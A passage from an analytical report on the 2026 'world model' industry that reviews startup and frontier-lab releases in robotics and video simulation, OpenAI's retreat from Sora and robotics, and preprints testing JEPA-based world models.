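3. The real and simulated robots carry out the same fixed series of movements, without correcting themselves, and the engineers compare what happens to the objects.
4. The system produces many variations of the task by changing the lighting, clutter, object positions, physical properties and camera angle.
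5. The controller practices in these variations. Where it fails, the system generates more practice of that kind.
6. The engineers rank versions of the controller in simulation and try the most promising on the real robot. The results help to correct the simulation.

The system avoids much of the cost of training on hardware, where somebody has to reset the objects after every attempt.

World Labs reports that controllers trained entirely in simulation ran on real robots for an hour without human help. In separate demonstrations, robots routed a power cord around a refrigerator, plugged and unplugged cables, moved test tubes, and picked single pens or pencils out of a pile. An hour of unattended work is a much harder test than a short video clip, although World Labs doesn't state how many times each robot completed its task in that hour. The training still depended indirectly on real data,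 because the engineers recorded real demonstrations to build the simulation, although World Labs claims "zero real-world training data".

World Labs tested whether the simulation could predict which controllers would do well at passing a cube from one robot arm to the other. It ran each controller through 2,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones, half of them with the cube outside the range of positions used in training. Controllers that did better in simulation also did better on the robot. With only 50 real trials for each condition, a measured success rate could be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction, so the method can probably distinguish good controllers from bad ones but not from slightly better ones. World Labs wrote that any robotics team could now use the system, but announced no price or public sign-up.

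### Runway's open model

Runway introduced GWM-1, a family of world models, in December 2025. Versions of it accept camera movements, robot movements or sound as actions. Runway's *Introducing Solaris* (2026), published on 31 August, presents an "interface world model", which generates a working website or app frame by frame as the user clicks on it, with no code underneath. This fits the formula quite well, with the screen as the state and a click as the action, though it sounds like a stretch of the term. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026), published three days later, presents a research preview of explorable worlds with sound.

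Runway then moved into controlling robots with Praxis-1, its first open-weight "world action model", which it announced in September in *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026). Only early partners could use it at first, but Runway promised a public release in "the coming months". From 11 November, anyone could download it under a license that allows commercial use. By then, the partners had run it on a walking humanoid, an industrial arm and a two-armed warehouse robot, according to Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026).

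Runway's Praxis-1 predicts a robot's next movements together with the video that should result. Unlike a world model in the strict sense, it chooses the actions itself, as a vision-language-action (VLA) model does, but it learns to choose them by also predicting their consequences. Runway built it because robot recordings are scarce and ordinary video is nearly unlimited, so a model that learns from video first should need fewer recordings.

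On RoboLab-120, a set of simulated tasks from Nvidia, Praxis-1 succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 attempts, compared with 42.9% for FLUX 3 Action and 36.8% for Nvidia's Cosmos3 Nano. If FLUX also had 1,200 attempts, Praxis-1 succeeded about 40 more times, a difference that could be due to chance. Its lead over Cosmos is too large to be explained by chance. Even Praxis-1 failed more than half the time, so buyers are unlikely to let it run a warehouse unsupervised.

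Runway also sells access to a robotics platform on which companies can test their controllers inside GWM-1 before trying them on a physical robot, according to its October homepage, *Building Real-World Intelligence*. Runway reported that, across eight controllers, scores in its simulation and in reality had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With so few controllers, the true figure could plausibly be below 0.8. Runway developed the system with Nvidia and the warehouse-robot company Berkshire Grey.

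The main slogan on Runway's homepage was "Real-World Intelligence", and the term "world model" appeared further down, in the description of the robotics tools. Runway was releasing more world models than before but using the label less prominently to describe itself, which is the opposite of what LeBrun's forecast would suggest.

### Nvidia and Odyssey

Nvidia releases its Cosmos models for free under a license that lets developers train them further on their own data. A general model has not been trained on data from a particular company's robot or cameras, and adapting it to them usually requires access to the weights. Nvidia earns its money mainly from chips, so a lack of direct sales is weak evidence about whether the models are useful.

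Nvidia also used Cosmos as the starting point for GR00T 2, a robot model it presented on 9 November. TMTPost describes the model in *世界模型变天了* ("The Weather Has Changed for World Models", 2026). GR00T 2 was trained on more than 430,000 hours of data, of which about 403,000 are video filmed from a person's point of view and only 23,500 come from people operating robots by remote control. It succeeded 40% of the time on 50 tasks that the robots had never practiced, and 95% of the time after five demonstrations of each task. If customers see similar results, they could set up a robot for a new job in an afternoon. In late November, Nvidia had not yet published the code but planned to do so in December.

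Odyssey opened its model, Odyssey-2 Pro, to developers much earlier, in late January 2026. It streams video at 720p and 22 frames a second, and a user can change the scene while it runs, for example by typing that a kitten appears. eWeek's *World Models Just Got Their GPT-2 Moment* compares this release and World Labs' API to GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Sessions lasted minutes, and Odyssey hoped to extend them to hours and then days. A typed event is a loose kind of action, but the video responds to it, so the model fits the strict definition better than Marble does.

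### Chinese releases

Most of the Chinese companies that used the label to raise money were startups. The prominent November releases came from much larger companies, which had little need for venture capital. These releases are further evidence that the term spread, but not that companies used it to raise money.

Huawei Cloud's CloudRobo-WM1.2 was the easiest to check because the company published its weights on 16 November, along with the code for running and further training it. The model predicts physical outcomes, such as whether a cup will slide or tip over when pushed, and directly outputs a robot's movements. Huawei Cloud trained it on about 27,500 hours of data from 33 types of robot body and reported average success rates of 89% and 82% on two sets of simulated tasks. At the launch, a robot inserted a plug, lost its grip and tried again. Huawei Cloud and the street-cleaning equipment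 maker Fulongma also began taking advance orders for a sweeping robot they had developed together, though TMTPost does not report that the robot uses this model.

Baidu showed Apollo World on 3 November. It simulates traffic in which other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians react to the self-driving car instead of following a recorded path, so a pedestrian behaves differently if the car slows down to let them cross. Baidu uses it to test driving software and runs a large robotaxi service, so the model has a commercial purpose even without outside buyers. At the same time, Baidu proposed that a world model must at least predict the future from the past and change its predictions when someone intervenes. These requirements are close to the strict definition and would rule out fixed video. So far only Baidu's own data support its claim that Apollo World meets them.

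On 24 November the carmaker Xpeng announced WorldGPT, a single model for cars, boats, drones, robot arms and humanoids, and the robotics company Galaxea announced G0.7. Galaxea's model predicts video during training but skips that step on the robot, going straight from camera images to movements. This saves time, and the robot needs only 60 milliseconds to generate an action on one consumer graphics card. But little of the world model remains in the installed product, which does the same job as a VLA. A customer could not tell from its behavior that it had been trained to predict video.

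### AMI's own record

AMI's chief executive had mocked companies that would borrow the name, but AMI had released less than most of the companies in the table. FutureSearch reported in August that theoretical papers on JEPA had appeared in the spring without weights or demonstrations. AMI's updates page still had a single entry, the launch notice from March. Outsiders could not compare AMI's work with anyone else's, though this was not a sign of failure so early in its planned year of research.

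AMI's clearest commercial tie is an exclusive partnership with Nabla to build health-care agents on AMI's world models. VentureBeat says the partnership aims to simulate complicated hospital operations and reduce the mental load on staff. Because LeBrun is also Nabla's chairman, the partnership is weak evidence of demand from independent customers. It could also produce a working system that the public never sees.

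LeCun has given several timelines for AMI. At the launch he told WIRED that it would release its first models "quickly", and that people might not notice. In July he told the BBC that the company would spend the rest of 2026 refining its model and hoped for industrial uses in 2027. He also aims for fairly universal intelligent systems within three to five years, which would mean 2029–2031. These statements are compatible if the early releases are small research models, but only the 2027 date can soon be used to check whether AMI is on schedule.

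FutureSearch's median estimate for AMI's first public release of a product, model or API was May 2028, with an 80% interval from March 2027 to January 2031. The interval is wide because two precedents point in opposite directions. LeCun's laboratory at Meta regularly published models alongside its papers, and AMI could release something early if it keeps that habit. Safe Superintelligence, another well-funded research startup, is a precedent for going a long time without a release. AMI's recent output and its private arrangement with Nabla also pointed toward a later date.

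The forecast's criterion is easy to meet, because even a small downloadable research model would count. FutureSearch therefore seems to have given too little weight to LeCun's stated plans and his record at Meta. Its author admits to believing in LLMs but says they try to be objective. In the same article, FutureSearch gave AMI a 15% chance of beating frontier LLMs on a recognized benchmark before 2028, partly because AMI would first have to enter such a contest. LeBrun had told TechCrunch in July that world models complement LLMs rather than replace them, which makes AMI less likely to enter one publicly.

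AMI was just as guarded in September, when co-founder Michael Rabbat declined at the All In conference to describe what it was preparing and said the company would discuss it when it was ready. He then said by email that AMI was still researching and building and had no product or timetable to announce, according to Servan's article for the French site Begeek, *World models : le grand flou sur le business* (2026). TMTPost's survey of November's releases does not include an AMI model either.

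### Why the companies would not discuss products

Alex de Vigan of Physicl, which supplies training data, told Begeek that he knew his customers found the data useful but did not know exactly what they used it for. He said he could have made better data if they had told him.

Begeek's explanation is that the companies fear competition. If one reveals a profitable use for world models, OpenAI, Anthropic or another well-funded startup might rush into the same market. The article compares this to the universe imagined by the science-fiction writer Cixin Liu, a dark forest where anyone who makes a noise attracts hunters. The fear is reasonable, because a small company's head start helps little if a frontier lab can hire more researchers and buy more chips.

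A less flattering explanation is that the companies have not decided what to sell. Begeek observes that AMI has already touched on robotics, biomedicine, manufacturing and software for doctors, and cannot pursue them all. AMI has little reason to choose while investors keep funding it. LeCun told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that a world model could help control factories, jet engines, chemical processes, human cells and a patient's blood sugar. Fortune (2026) noted that the near-term uses of world models were less apparent than those of AI coding tools.

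In AMI's case, the reason is probably more indecision than secrecy. LeCun has already told competitors which industries interest him, so secrecy protects little except the order in which AMI will approach them. AMI expects its first industrial uses in 2027 and may not know that order yet. World Labs has published Atlas's general design and Runway has given away Praxis-1 despite any fear of competitors, but both had something ready to release.

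## What the frontier labs said and did

Begeek suggested that world-model startups were keeping quiet because a frontier lab might rush into their market. OpenAI spent most of 2026 moving away from that market. It closed its video generator, Sora, in April, and in November it broke up a robotics team that had grown out of its research on simulating the world.

The frontier labs are most relevant to the research claim, that companies will redirect their work from LLMs to world models. Each lab's spending on the two would be the best evidence, but the labs rarely publish it, so most of the evidence comes from their statements, hiring and releases.

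### OpenAI before the forecast

OpenAI had more justification for talking about world models than many of the startups that did. In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the company wrote that its Sora team had been working on more advanced world simulation, and that such systems would be "critical for training AI models that deeply understand the physical world". Bill Peebles, who led the team, discussed the same idea with investors in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, which refers to the model's "internal world simulators".

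According to 宋 (2026), in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* ("OpenAI Disbands Its Robotics Team"), OpenAI's robotics team had a two-stage plan for using this work at the start of 2026. OpenAI would first train a video model like Sora until it had learned how objects tend to move and collide. It would then distill that knowledge into a robot controller by training a second model to reproduce what the first had learned. The plan relied on Gu's argument that a video model has to learn some physics.

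OpenAI was also collecting data from real robots. 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026) draws on a Business Insider investigation of a laboratory in San Francisco that the company began building in February 2025. By January 2026, about 100 people worked there in three shifts. Each worker moved a 3D-printed controller, and a robot arm copied the movement while cameras recorded it. Early tasks included putting a rubber duck in a cup, and later ones included folding clothes and putting bread in a toaster. OpenAI planned a second laboratory in Richmond, California, and was looking for American suppliers of motors and gearboxes.

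Before LeBrun made his forecast, OpenAI was already doing much of what the research claim describes, though on a small scale compared with its language models. OpenAI would have had to do considerably more of this by December to support the claim.

### The end of Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March, 15 days after the forecast, that it would close Sora. The website and app shut down on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the end date for the API.

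Sora needed a lot of computing power at a time when every frontier lab was short of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI also faced stronger competition from Anthropic and Google. Sora's audience was shrinking, and downloads had fallen 45% by January. Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to license more than 200 characters for AI videos, but the deal collapsed before any money changed hands.

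China Daily (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the company would concentrate on AI agents and a new model code-named Spud. The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two stage Sora shutdown* describes a wider plan to move computing power to coding tools and business customers, much as Anthropic had done.

A spokesperson told Axios that the Sora researchers would continue "world simulation research to advance robotics" after the app closed, and The Decoder reported a long-term goal of "automating the physical economy". The researchers were unlikely to get any of the chips that Sora had been using, which could have expanded their work, because Altman's note put agents and Spud first. Peebles announced on 17 April that he was leaving, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026).

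Six months later, in October, Peebles was trying to get Sora back. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported on talks between OpenAI and a startup he had founded with the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sujay Jaswa, a former chief financial officer of Dropbox. The startup makes AI video for film-makers. According to the account of that report in 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), it would adapt Sora and sell it as professional software or a service, and OpenAI would receive shares in return.

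OpenAI and the startup had not agreed on whether the startup would get Sora's weights, which AI companies guard closely. Without them, it could customize the model only as far as OpenAI's systems allowed. Neither had commented publicly when 智东西 published its account. The startup was also negotiating a large funding round and hoped to train its own video model, so it may want Sora mainly to start selling sooner.

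The plan has little to do with world models. Peebles once described Sora as a step toward simulating the world, but a film studio mostly wants good-looking shots that a director can control. If the deal goes through, Sora will return as the kind of product Runway had been trying to expand beyond.

### How world simulation became robotics

OpenAI kept its promise to the Sora researchers for a while. On 31 May, Altman announced that the company was hiring for OpenAI Robotics. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* reported that the team had grown out of a world-simulation research program led by Aditya Ramesh, which had absorbed the Sora team. Altman wanted robots to help skilled workers build infrastructure in the near term, and eventually wanted everyone to have a personal robot. OpenAI was also developing a humanoid robot, which he hoped to show in 2027.

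Business Insider counted 11 robotics openings in May and 27 in September, some with a base salary of up to $500,000, 凤凰网科技 reports. The jobs covered machine learning, motors, electronics and data collection. This was the best evidence for the research claim at any frontier lab that year, because a company was spending money on people who would teach machines to act in the physical world. But many of the jobs were in ordinary robot engineering and would have been needed whatever kind of model controlled the robot.

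Altman's announcement is some evidence against LeBrun's forecast, because OpenAI had a research program called world simulation and Altman called it "robotics" when he presented it to the public. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that he had considered making robotics and consumer hardware separate businesses with their own investors. He dropped the idea partly because OpenAI might still have had to include their losses in its accounts.

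OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) covers more than 20 announcements from the company's developer conference on 29 September, under headings about working with AI, tools for developers, ChatGPT plug-ins and subscriptions. None of the headings is about robots, but this means little because companies don't normally present robots at a conference for software developers. The event does show which products OpenAI was presenting to its 1.2 billion weekly users.

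### The break-up of the robotics team

On 13 November, Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that the separate team no longer existed. Its researchers had joined the main research organization under Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The applied robotics and hardware staff had moved to the Applied division under Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The change was so recent that OpenAI still had a booth that week at CoRL, a robotics conference in Austin, though it was empty when Fortune visited.

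OpenAI told Fortune it was trying to speed up its work on robots and had changed its mind about how. At the start of the year, its researchers had thought the best approach was to build on Sora and similar models. Since then, general models such as GPT-6 Astra had proved able to control robots directly. If the main model is already learning to control robots, researchers who want better robots should help improve that model, and they no longer need to start with a video model.

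It was surprising that OpenAI's Astra could specify where a robot's gripper should go without extra training on robot demonstrations. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, explains that in 2022 Google's SayCan system used an LLM only to divide a chore into steps, such as fetching a rag before wiping up a spill, while other software moved the robot. A year later, Google trained a language model with vision on 130,000 robot demonstrations to produce RT-2, the first vision-language-action model (VLA). Soon after Astra's release on 3 September, an OpenAI robotics employee gave it a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and its fifth painting was remarkably good. In October, Astra also beat the best specialized robot model in a simulated test that Nvidia's researchers ran.

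Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI seemed to regard robotics as "no longer a special problem". On this view, controlling a robot is one more use for a general model, like writing code or reviewing contracts.

Money probably mattered too. OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter. It was also trying to close a funding round and preparing for a possible stock-market listing in early 2027. Altman had told the company in 2025 to give up "side quests". A team with its own laboratory, hardware engineers and plans for a humanoid robot was an obvious candidate for cuts, even if the technical argument was sincere. 宋 thinks Astra's results may have given OpenAI a reason to reconsider the team, and the losses may have made the question more urgent.

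OpenAI is a strong counterexample to the idea that every company would adopt the label to raise money. It was looking for investors in the autumn of 2026, and after years of work on world simulation, it could have truthfully used the words "world model" if investors had been paying extra for them. Instead, it told Fortune that its general models had made a separate effort unnecessary.

OpenAI did not abandon robots. OpenAI engineer David Schnurr replied on X that 15 robotics jobs were still open, according to *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队* (钟, 2026). Those were less than 2% of the more than 800 jobs OpenAI was advertising. That share is only a rough guide to spending, because it leaves out existing staff and computing power. OpenAI has not announced how it will divide its budget after the reorganization, or what will happen to the data-collection laboratory.

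OpenAI had made a similar choice before. In 2019 it showed a robot hand turning the faces of a Rubik's cube. Researchers had trained the hand in simulation, varying the friction and weight of objects so that it could cope with the real world. OpenAI closed the project in 2020, and co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later explained that robot data was scarce and that other methods offered a faster route to human-level AI. The success of language models, which could learn from the whole internet, more than justified that decision. As 宋 points out, this doesn't prove that OpenAI is right this time. OpenAI had to restart its work on robots in 2024.

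### What roboticists objected to

Several roboticists doubt that a general model can replace specialized ones. Russ Tedrake of MIT argued that robotics companies working on factory floors gather physical data about each site that general datasets can't reproduce (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*). For example, a company that has watched its robots handle a particular car part for a year has data on how they drop it that isn't on the internet.

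Speed is a more immediate problem. In the Nvidia test, Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds to choose its next action, 凤凰网科技 reports. The simulation could pause while Astra computed, but a conveyor belt would keep moving. Galaxea's specialized model takes 60 milliseconds, about 1/300 as long, though one of Astra's decisions may cover a longer movement. Astra is also far too large to run on a robot. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that robots would probably still need a small model on board in case the internet connection failed. O'Shei adds that factories need predictable control and safety systems that work with or without a network.

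Precision is another difficulty. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, said in November that the best general models understand and plan well but often fail in the last few millimeters when they have to fit parts together. In October, after Unitree connected GPT-6 to its robots and got better results than it expected, he had said that the biggest mistake of his career was not believing in AI enough. Unitree still trains its own robot model. People in China's robotics industry told 宋 that GPT helps but cannot yet replace a model made for robots.

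Others think OpenAI may be right. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could well be good at both reasoning and movement. The objections about speed and size look temporary, because AI companies have repeatedly made models of a given ability smaller and faster. Tedrake's objection will probably last longer. Even a faster model would need data on how a particular factory's parts behave, and OpenAI would have to collect that data or persuade its customers to share it.

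None of these objections supports world models in particular, since a small, fast model trained on factory data could be a VLA that predicts nothing. If the roboticists are right, OpenAI was wrong to break up its robotics team, but its original plan to learn physics from Sora could still have been a mistake. Robotics is not a safe market for OpenAI's competitors in world models either, because the best customers for such models might find that a general model and some of their own data are enough.

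### Google DeepMind

Of the frontier labs, Google DeepMind most clearly kept working on world models throughout the year. Before the forecast, it had released three versions of Genie, and Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had built a driving simulator on Genie 3. By May, DeepMind also offered Project Genie, a research preview that let people create interactive places from simple prompts, according to Goldman.

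In August it lost some of the people behind this work when Jack Parker-Holder and two colleagues left to found Emulate. The same month, Demis Hassabis, who had led the laboratory since its founding, moved from chief executive to chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu succeeded him as chief executive, according to Dina.

Genie 4 came out in October, so the departures did not end the project. But its release is weak evidence of what Kavukcuoglu wants, because it came only two months after the change of leadership, and most of the development must have been decided earlier. The amount of computing power the next version receives will be better evidence.

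Unlike OpenAI, the laboratory also continued to make specialized robot models. It released Gemini Robotics 2 during the five and a half months when OpenAI had a public robotics team. On 10 November, three days before the Fortune report, it published results from two Mercedes factories, in Germany and Hungary. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 moved metal brackets from a bin into containers in the order the production line needed them. Google reported a success rate of 96%.

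According to 凤凰网科技, Gemini Robotics ER tracked the production process and estimated how much of the task was done, while Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google had trained on robot movements, controlled the arms and hands. Engineers also used the general model Gemini 4 Argon to build simulated practice environments and analyze failures. Google has not published the robot's long-term breakdown rate or running costs, so the trial doesn't establish that a factory would save money. The trial does show that Google still thought it worth training a separate model for movement, even though it has one of the best general models.

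That separate model is not necessarily a world model. Google's actual world-model project is Genie, and the company has not said what share of its spending goes to it. Quartz reported early in the year that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were putting tens of billions of dollars into larger language models. If that is right, Genie must account for a small part of Google's total spending, but the project continued after losing its best-known researchers.

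### Meta after LeCun

Meta turned away from LeCun's ideas before LeBrun made his forecast. LeCun said in July, in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, that Mark Zuckerberg had supported the world-model project, but that Meta's AI organization shifted its focus in 2025 to catching up on LLMs. The people behind the change believed that larger LLMs would lead to human-level AI, which LeCun had publicly denied.

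LeCun gave a second reason for leaving Meta, which he considered more important. He wants to sell world models to industry, and Meta does not sell to industrial companies. This explanation is plausible because Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising, though as a founder LeCun has good reason to describe his old employer as unsuited to his new company's technology.

Some of Meta's research continued after the change of course, at least at first. Meta released V-JEPA 2 in June 2025, the same month it invested in Scale AI and hired Alexandr Wang. It is less clear how much of the work continued after LeCun left in November. Some of his colleagues, including Michael Rabbat, went with him to AMI.

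Meta may return to world models as a buyer. LeCun has suggested that Meta could be AMI's first customer, and Quartz remarked that Meta might end up paying for what it had refused to build. Such a contract would be good news for AMI but would not show that Meta had changed its research, since a company can buy a component while its own researchers work on something else.

### xAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon

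xAI's interest also predates the forecast. It had hired people from Nvidia to build world models for video games, according to Quartz. In October 2026, The Information contrasted OpenAI's retreat from video with xAI and Google, which had "forged ahead". That suggests that xAI continued, though a company can make better videos without making a world model.

Anthropic built its business on language models and has come to robots by the same route as OpenAI. 凤凰网科技 reports that on 9 November Anthropic showed Claude using a robot arm to solve a Rubik's cube, unscrew bottle caps and paint. Claude is a general model that people mostly use for writing code and other office work. OpenAI's 2019 robot hand used a controller trained for that one task and a separate algorithm that computed the cube's solution. Both labs now think a general model can take on work that once needed its own research team.

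Anthropic's demonstrations fit the broadest definition of a world model, since Claude must be able to predict roughly what twisting the gripper will do to a bottle cap. They do not support the research claim, because Anthropic applied its main model to robots without having to shift its training away from language.

Amazon came closer than any other large American company to a new commitment. By October it was in talks to buy the interactive-video startup Decart. If completed, the purchase would bring a research team into a company that had not been prominent in the field. AMI's backing from Bezos Expeditions is not an Amazon investment, because the money is Jeff Bezos's own.

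Microsoft had its game simulator, Muse, before the forecast, so it is not a newcomer to world models. Muse alone doesn't show whether Microsoft has put more or less effort into them since.

### Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance

In China, the evidence for the forecast is much stronger among startups than among the largest technology companies. ByteDance's success in video had pushed smaller competitors toward the "world model" label, but ByteDance had less need of it because it could fund research from its own profits. Its video generator, Seedance 2.5, continues the company's earlier work.

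Lin Junyang left Alibaba's Qwen team for his own world-model startup. He may have wanted to do work that Alibaba would not support, but senior researchers at every large lab could raise large sums in 2026, and most did not need a disagreement with their employer as a reason to leave.

There is not enough evidence to say whether Microsoft, Alibaba or Tencent changed direction. This doesn't mean they were silent, since all three publish a great deal of research and a large project can get less attention than a billion-dollar startup.

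### Fear of falling behind, or two tools for different jobs

AMI's two leaders explained the labs' behavior differently in July. LeCun said at the RAISE conference that Silicon Valley was in "a trench that everybody is digging" and could not leave LLMs for fear of falling behind. He also called LLMs "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as industrial video. LeBrun told TechCrunch that world models complement LLMs, which implies that a company can sensibly invest in both.

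LeCun's explanation fits the closure of Sora well. OpenAI was short of chips and Anthropic and Google were gaining on it, so OpenAI moved computing power away from video to defend its position in coding and business software. The explanation also fits LeCun's account of Meta in 2025, when the company had fallen behind on LLMs and gave up other things to catch up.

It fits November less well. OpenAI broke up its robotics team after a general model did something that its own researchers had expected to require a video model. Fear of Anthropic may have added to the pressure, but the results would have been reason enough. Astra's paintings and Claude's work with a robot arm also count against LeCun's remark about uselessness, if he meant it to cover these systems. He could reply that they take in images as well as text and are not pure LLMs, but then his remark would be less relevant to what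 the labs are building.

Google's work is the main evidence for LeBrun's view. It develops Gemini and Genie side by side, and in the Mercedes trial a reasoning model and a movement model did different parts of one job. World Labs' Chisel combines Gemini and Atlas in a similar way. LeBrun has a commercial interest in this view, because most of AMI's future customers already use LLMs and would rather add a product than replace one, but these examples show that companies are combining the two kinds of model.

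OpenAI's experience is also a problem for LeBrun. In January, OpenAI planned to use a video model and a general model as complements, with the video model supplying the physical understanding that the general model lacked. By November, it thought the general model could do without the video model. If other labs find the same, world models will compete with LLMs in robotics and will start with far less money.

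LeBrun's description fits the record somewhat better. LeCun is right that the labs put LLMs first, but Google's work on Genie shows that a lab can do that without giving up world models. Google can afford both more easily than OpenAI, which is losing billions of dollars a quarter, so the difference between the two companies may have as much to do with their finances as with their beliefs about AI.

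Where the evidence allows, the table marks each lab as having changed direction, continued earlier work, retreated or stayed silent. No lab clearly changed direction. None is marked silent, because confirming that would require a thorough search of the company's publications.

| Lab | Before March 2026 | By December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | World simulation through Sora, and a plan to use it for robots | Closed Sora and moved robotics researchers to general models | Retreated from world models, though not from robots |
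| Google DeepMind | Three versions of Genie, and robot models | Released Genie 4 and tested robots in factories, despite losing Genie researchers | Continued earlier work |
| Meta | V-JEPA 2, then a turn to LLMs in 2025 | LeCun and some colleagues at AMI | Retreated, but before the forecast |
| xAI | Hired researchers to build world models for games | Still investing in video | Probably continued earlier work |
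| Anthropic | General language models | Showed Claude controlling a robot arm | Continued earlier work, on general models |
| Amazon | Not prominent in the field | In talks in October to buy Decart | Would change direction if it completed the purchase |
| ByteDance | Video generators | Seedance 2.5 | Continued earlier work, on video |
| Microsoft | Muse, a game simulator | No change established | Unclear |
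| Alibaba | Qwen language models | Lost Lin Junyang to a world-model startup of his own | Unclear |
| Tencent | Not established | Not established | Unclear |

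## What tests and papers showed about the approach

The frontier labs' reluctance does not settle whether world models work, because the labs could have ignored good evidence. In late May 2026, LeCun and colleagues released two preprints within days of each other. One made his side's best theoretical case by proving that, under certain conditions, a type of JEPA recovers the quantities that determine its input. The other showed that current world models often fail when something as minor as the background color changes.

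Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) called the preprints the sharpest technical test yet of LeCun's bet. They are evidence about his approach more than about his company, since their authors listed affiliations with universities and other institutions but not with AMI.

### The proof and its conditions

The frames of a video can all depend on a few underlying quantities, such as the angles of a robot's joints. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) works out when an encoder trained with LeJEPA, the method behind LeWorldModel, will learn to recover those quantities from the pixels alone. LeJEPA trains the encoder to give similar descriptions to two views of the same thing, such as neighboring frames, and uses SIGReg to keep the descriptions spread out in an even bell curve.

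The proof assumes that the quantities vary independently of one another, that their distribution stays the same over time, and that each one changes by the addition of random noise. It also assumes that they follow a bell curve and change according to this rule:

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

Here z is a quantity's present value, z′ is its value a moment later, η is fresh noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value carries over. Klindt and colleagues proved that in such a world the encoder reaches the lowest possible loss if and only if it outputs the true quantities, perhaps rotated or mirrored.

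Distortion makes a quantity harder to predict. An undistorted copy has a correlation of ρ with its own value a moment later, but a part that depends on the square has a correlation of only ρ², or 0.81 if ρ is 0.9. Training rewards the encoder for making neighboring descriptions agree, so any curved distortion increases the loss.

A rotation is often harmless. With two joint angles, the encoder might output 0.6 times the first angle plus 0.8 times the second, and −0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. Each output mixes both joints, but the distance between any two poses stays the same. A planner whose only objective is to get close to a goal, and that correctly predicts what each action does, will therefore choose the same actions as it would with the true angles. Klindt and colleagues proved this too. Their guarantee does not cover an objective that treats one joint differently,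 such as one with a penalty for bending the elbow too far. *DSReg* (2026), a follow-up from October, aims to recover each quantity separately, though possibly in a different order or with its sign flipped.

Among all worlds that meet the other three assumptions, the guarantee holds only for those with a bell-curve distribution. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, taking some standard results as given. They also proved that small departures from perfect training cause only small errors.

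In the experiments, how well the encoder recovered the true quantities depended heavily on the conditions. The measure of recovery was R², the share of the variation in those quantities that a simple linear formula can reproduce from the encoder's output. On artificial data that met the assumptions, R² was above 0.999 even with 4,096 quantities, once the training batches were large enough. For encoders trained on pictures of a simulated two-jointed arm, R² reached 0.95 when the joint angles followed the bell curve. When the pictures came from recordings of a controller pursuing goals, total R² never exceeded 0.5.

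This would be awkward for a company that wants to train on its own recordings, because factory robots and skilled workers pursue goals and so keep returning to a few useful positions. Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but slow and possibly destructive with real machinery. The proof also covers only the encoder, which supplies s in the formula s′ = f(s, a). The model must still learn f, the effect of an action, which is the part a factory would pay for. The result is a good reason to keep studying JEPA, but an AI lab could accept the proof without changing its main training run.

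### Planning after small changes

LeCun and Balestriero also contributed to the companion preprint, *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026). The team built a common platform for training and testing world models because research groups kept rewriting the same planners in slightly different ways. They tested several models on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. Under conditions like those in training, LeWorldModel succeeded in 94% of attempts, DINO-WM in 92% and PLDM in 78%.

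The next tests changed the appearance of the scene. Scores in the "no change" row below are much lower than those figures, so the test conditions evidently differed, and the table's scores can be safely compared only with each other.

| What changed in Push-T | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Color of the agent | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Color of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
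| Shape of the agent | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

Changing the background color cut LeWorldModel's success rate by almost nine-tenths, even though the color doesn't affect how a block slides. These models had not learned to ignore the color behind the block, although JEPA's supporters argue that it can ignore irrelevant detail, such as the blades of grass in their example. PLDM still performed perfectly well with a differently shaped agent, so not every change caused a failure.

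In the preprint, Maes and colleagues also tested a controller that copies expert demonstrations and has no world model. It succeeded in 75% of attempts on Push-T, which was worse than all three world models. On a task with a cube, it succeeded in 84% of attempts, compared with 86% for DINO-WM, 72% for LeWorldModel and 62% for PLDM. A robotics company that already has demonstrations would want a clearer advantage before changing its methods.

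More accurate prediction may not improve planning. Maes and colleagues ran 256 attempts in each of four increasingly unfamiliar settings and found that the model's prediction error was about as large in successful attempts as in failed ones. In October, *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for JEPA models. Training checks predictions one step ahead from a real observation, but a planner feeds each prediction back into the model for many steps, without new observations to correct errors and in situations the training data may not cover.

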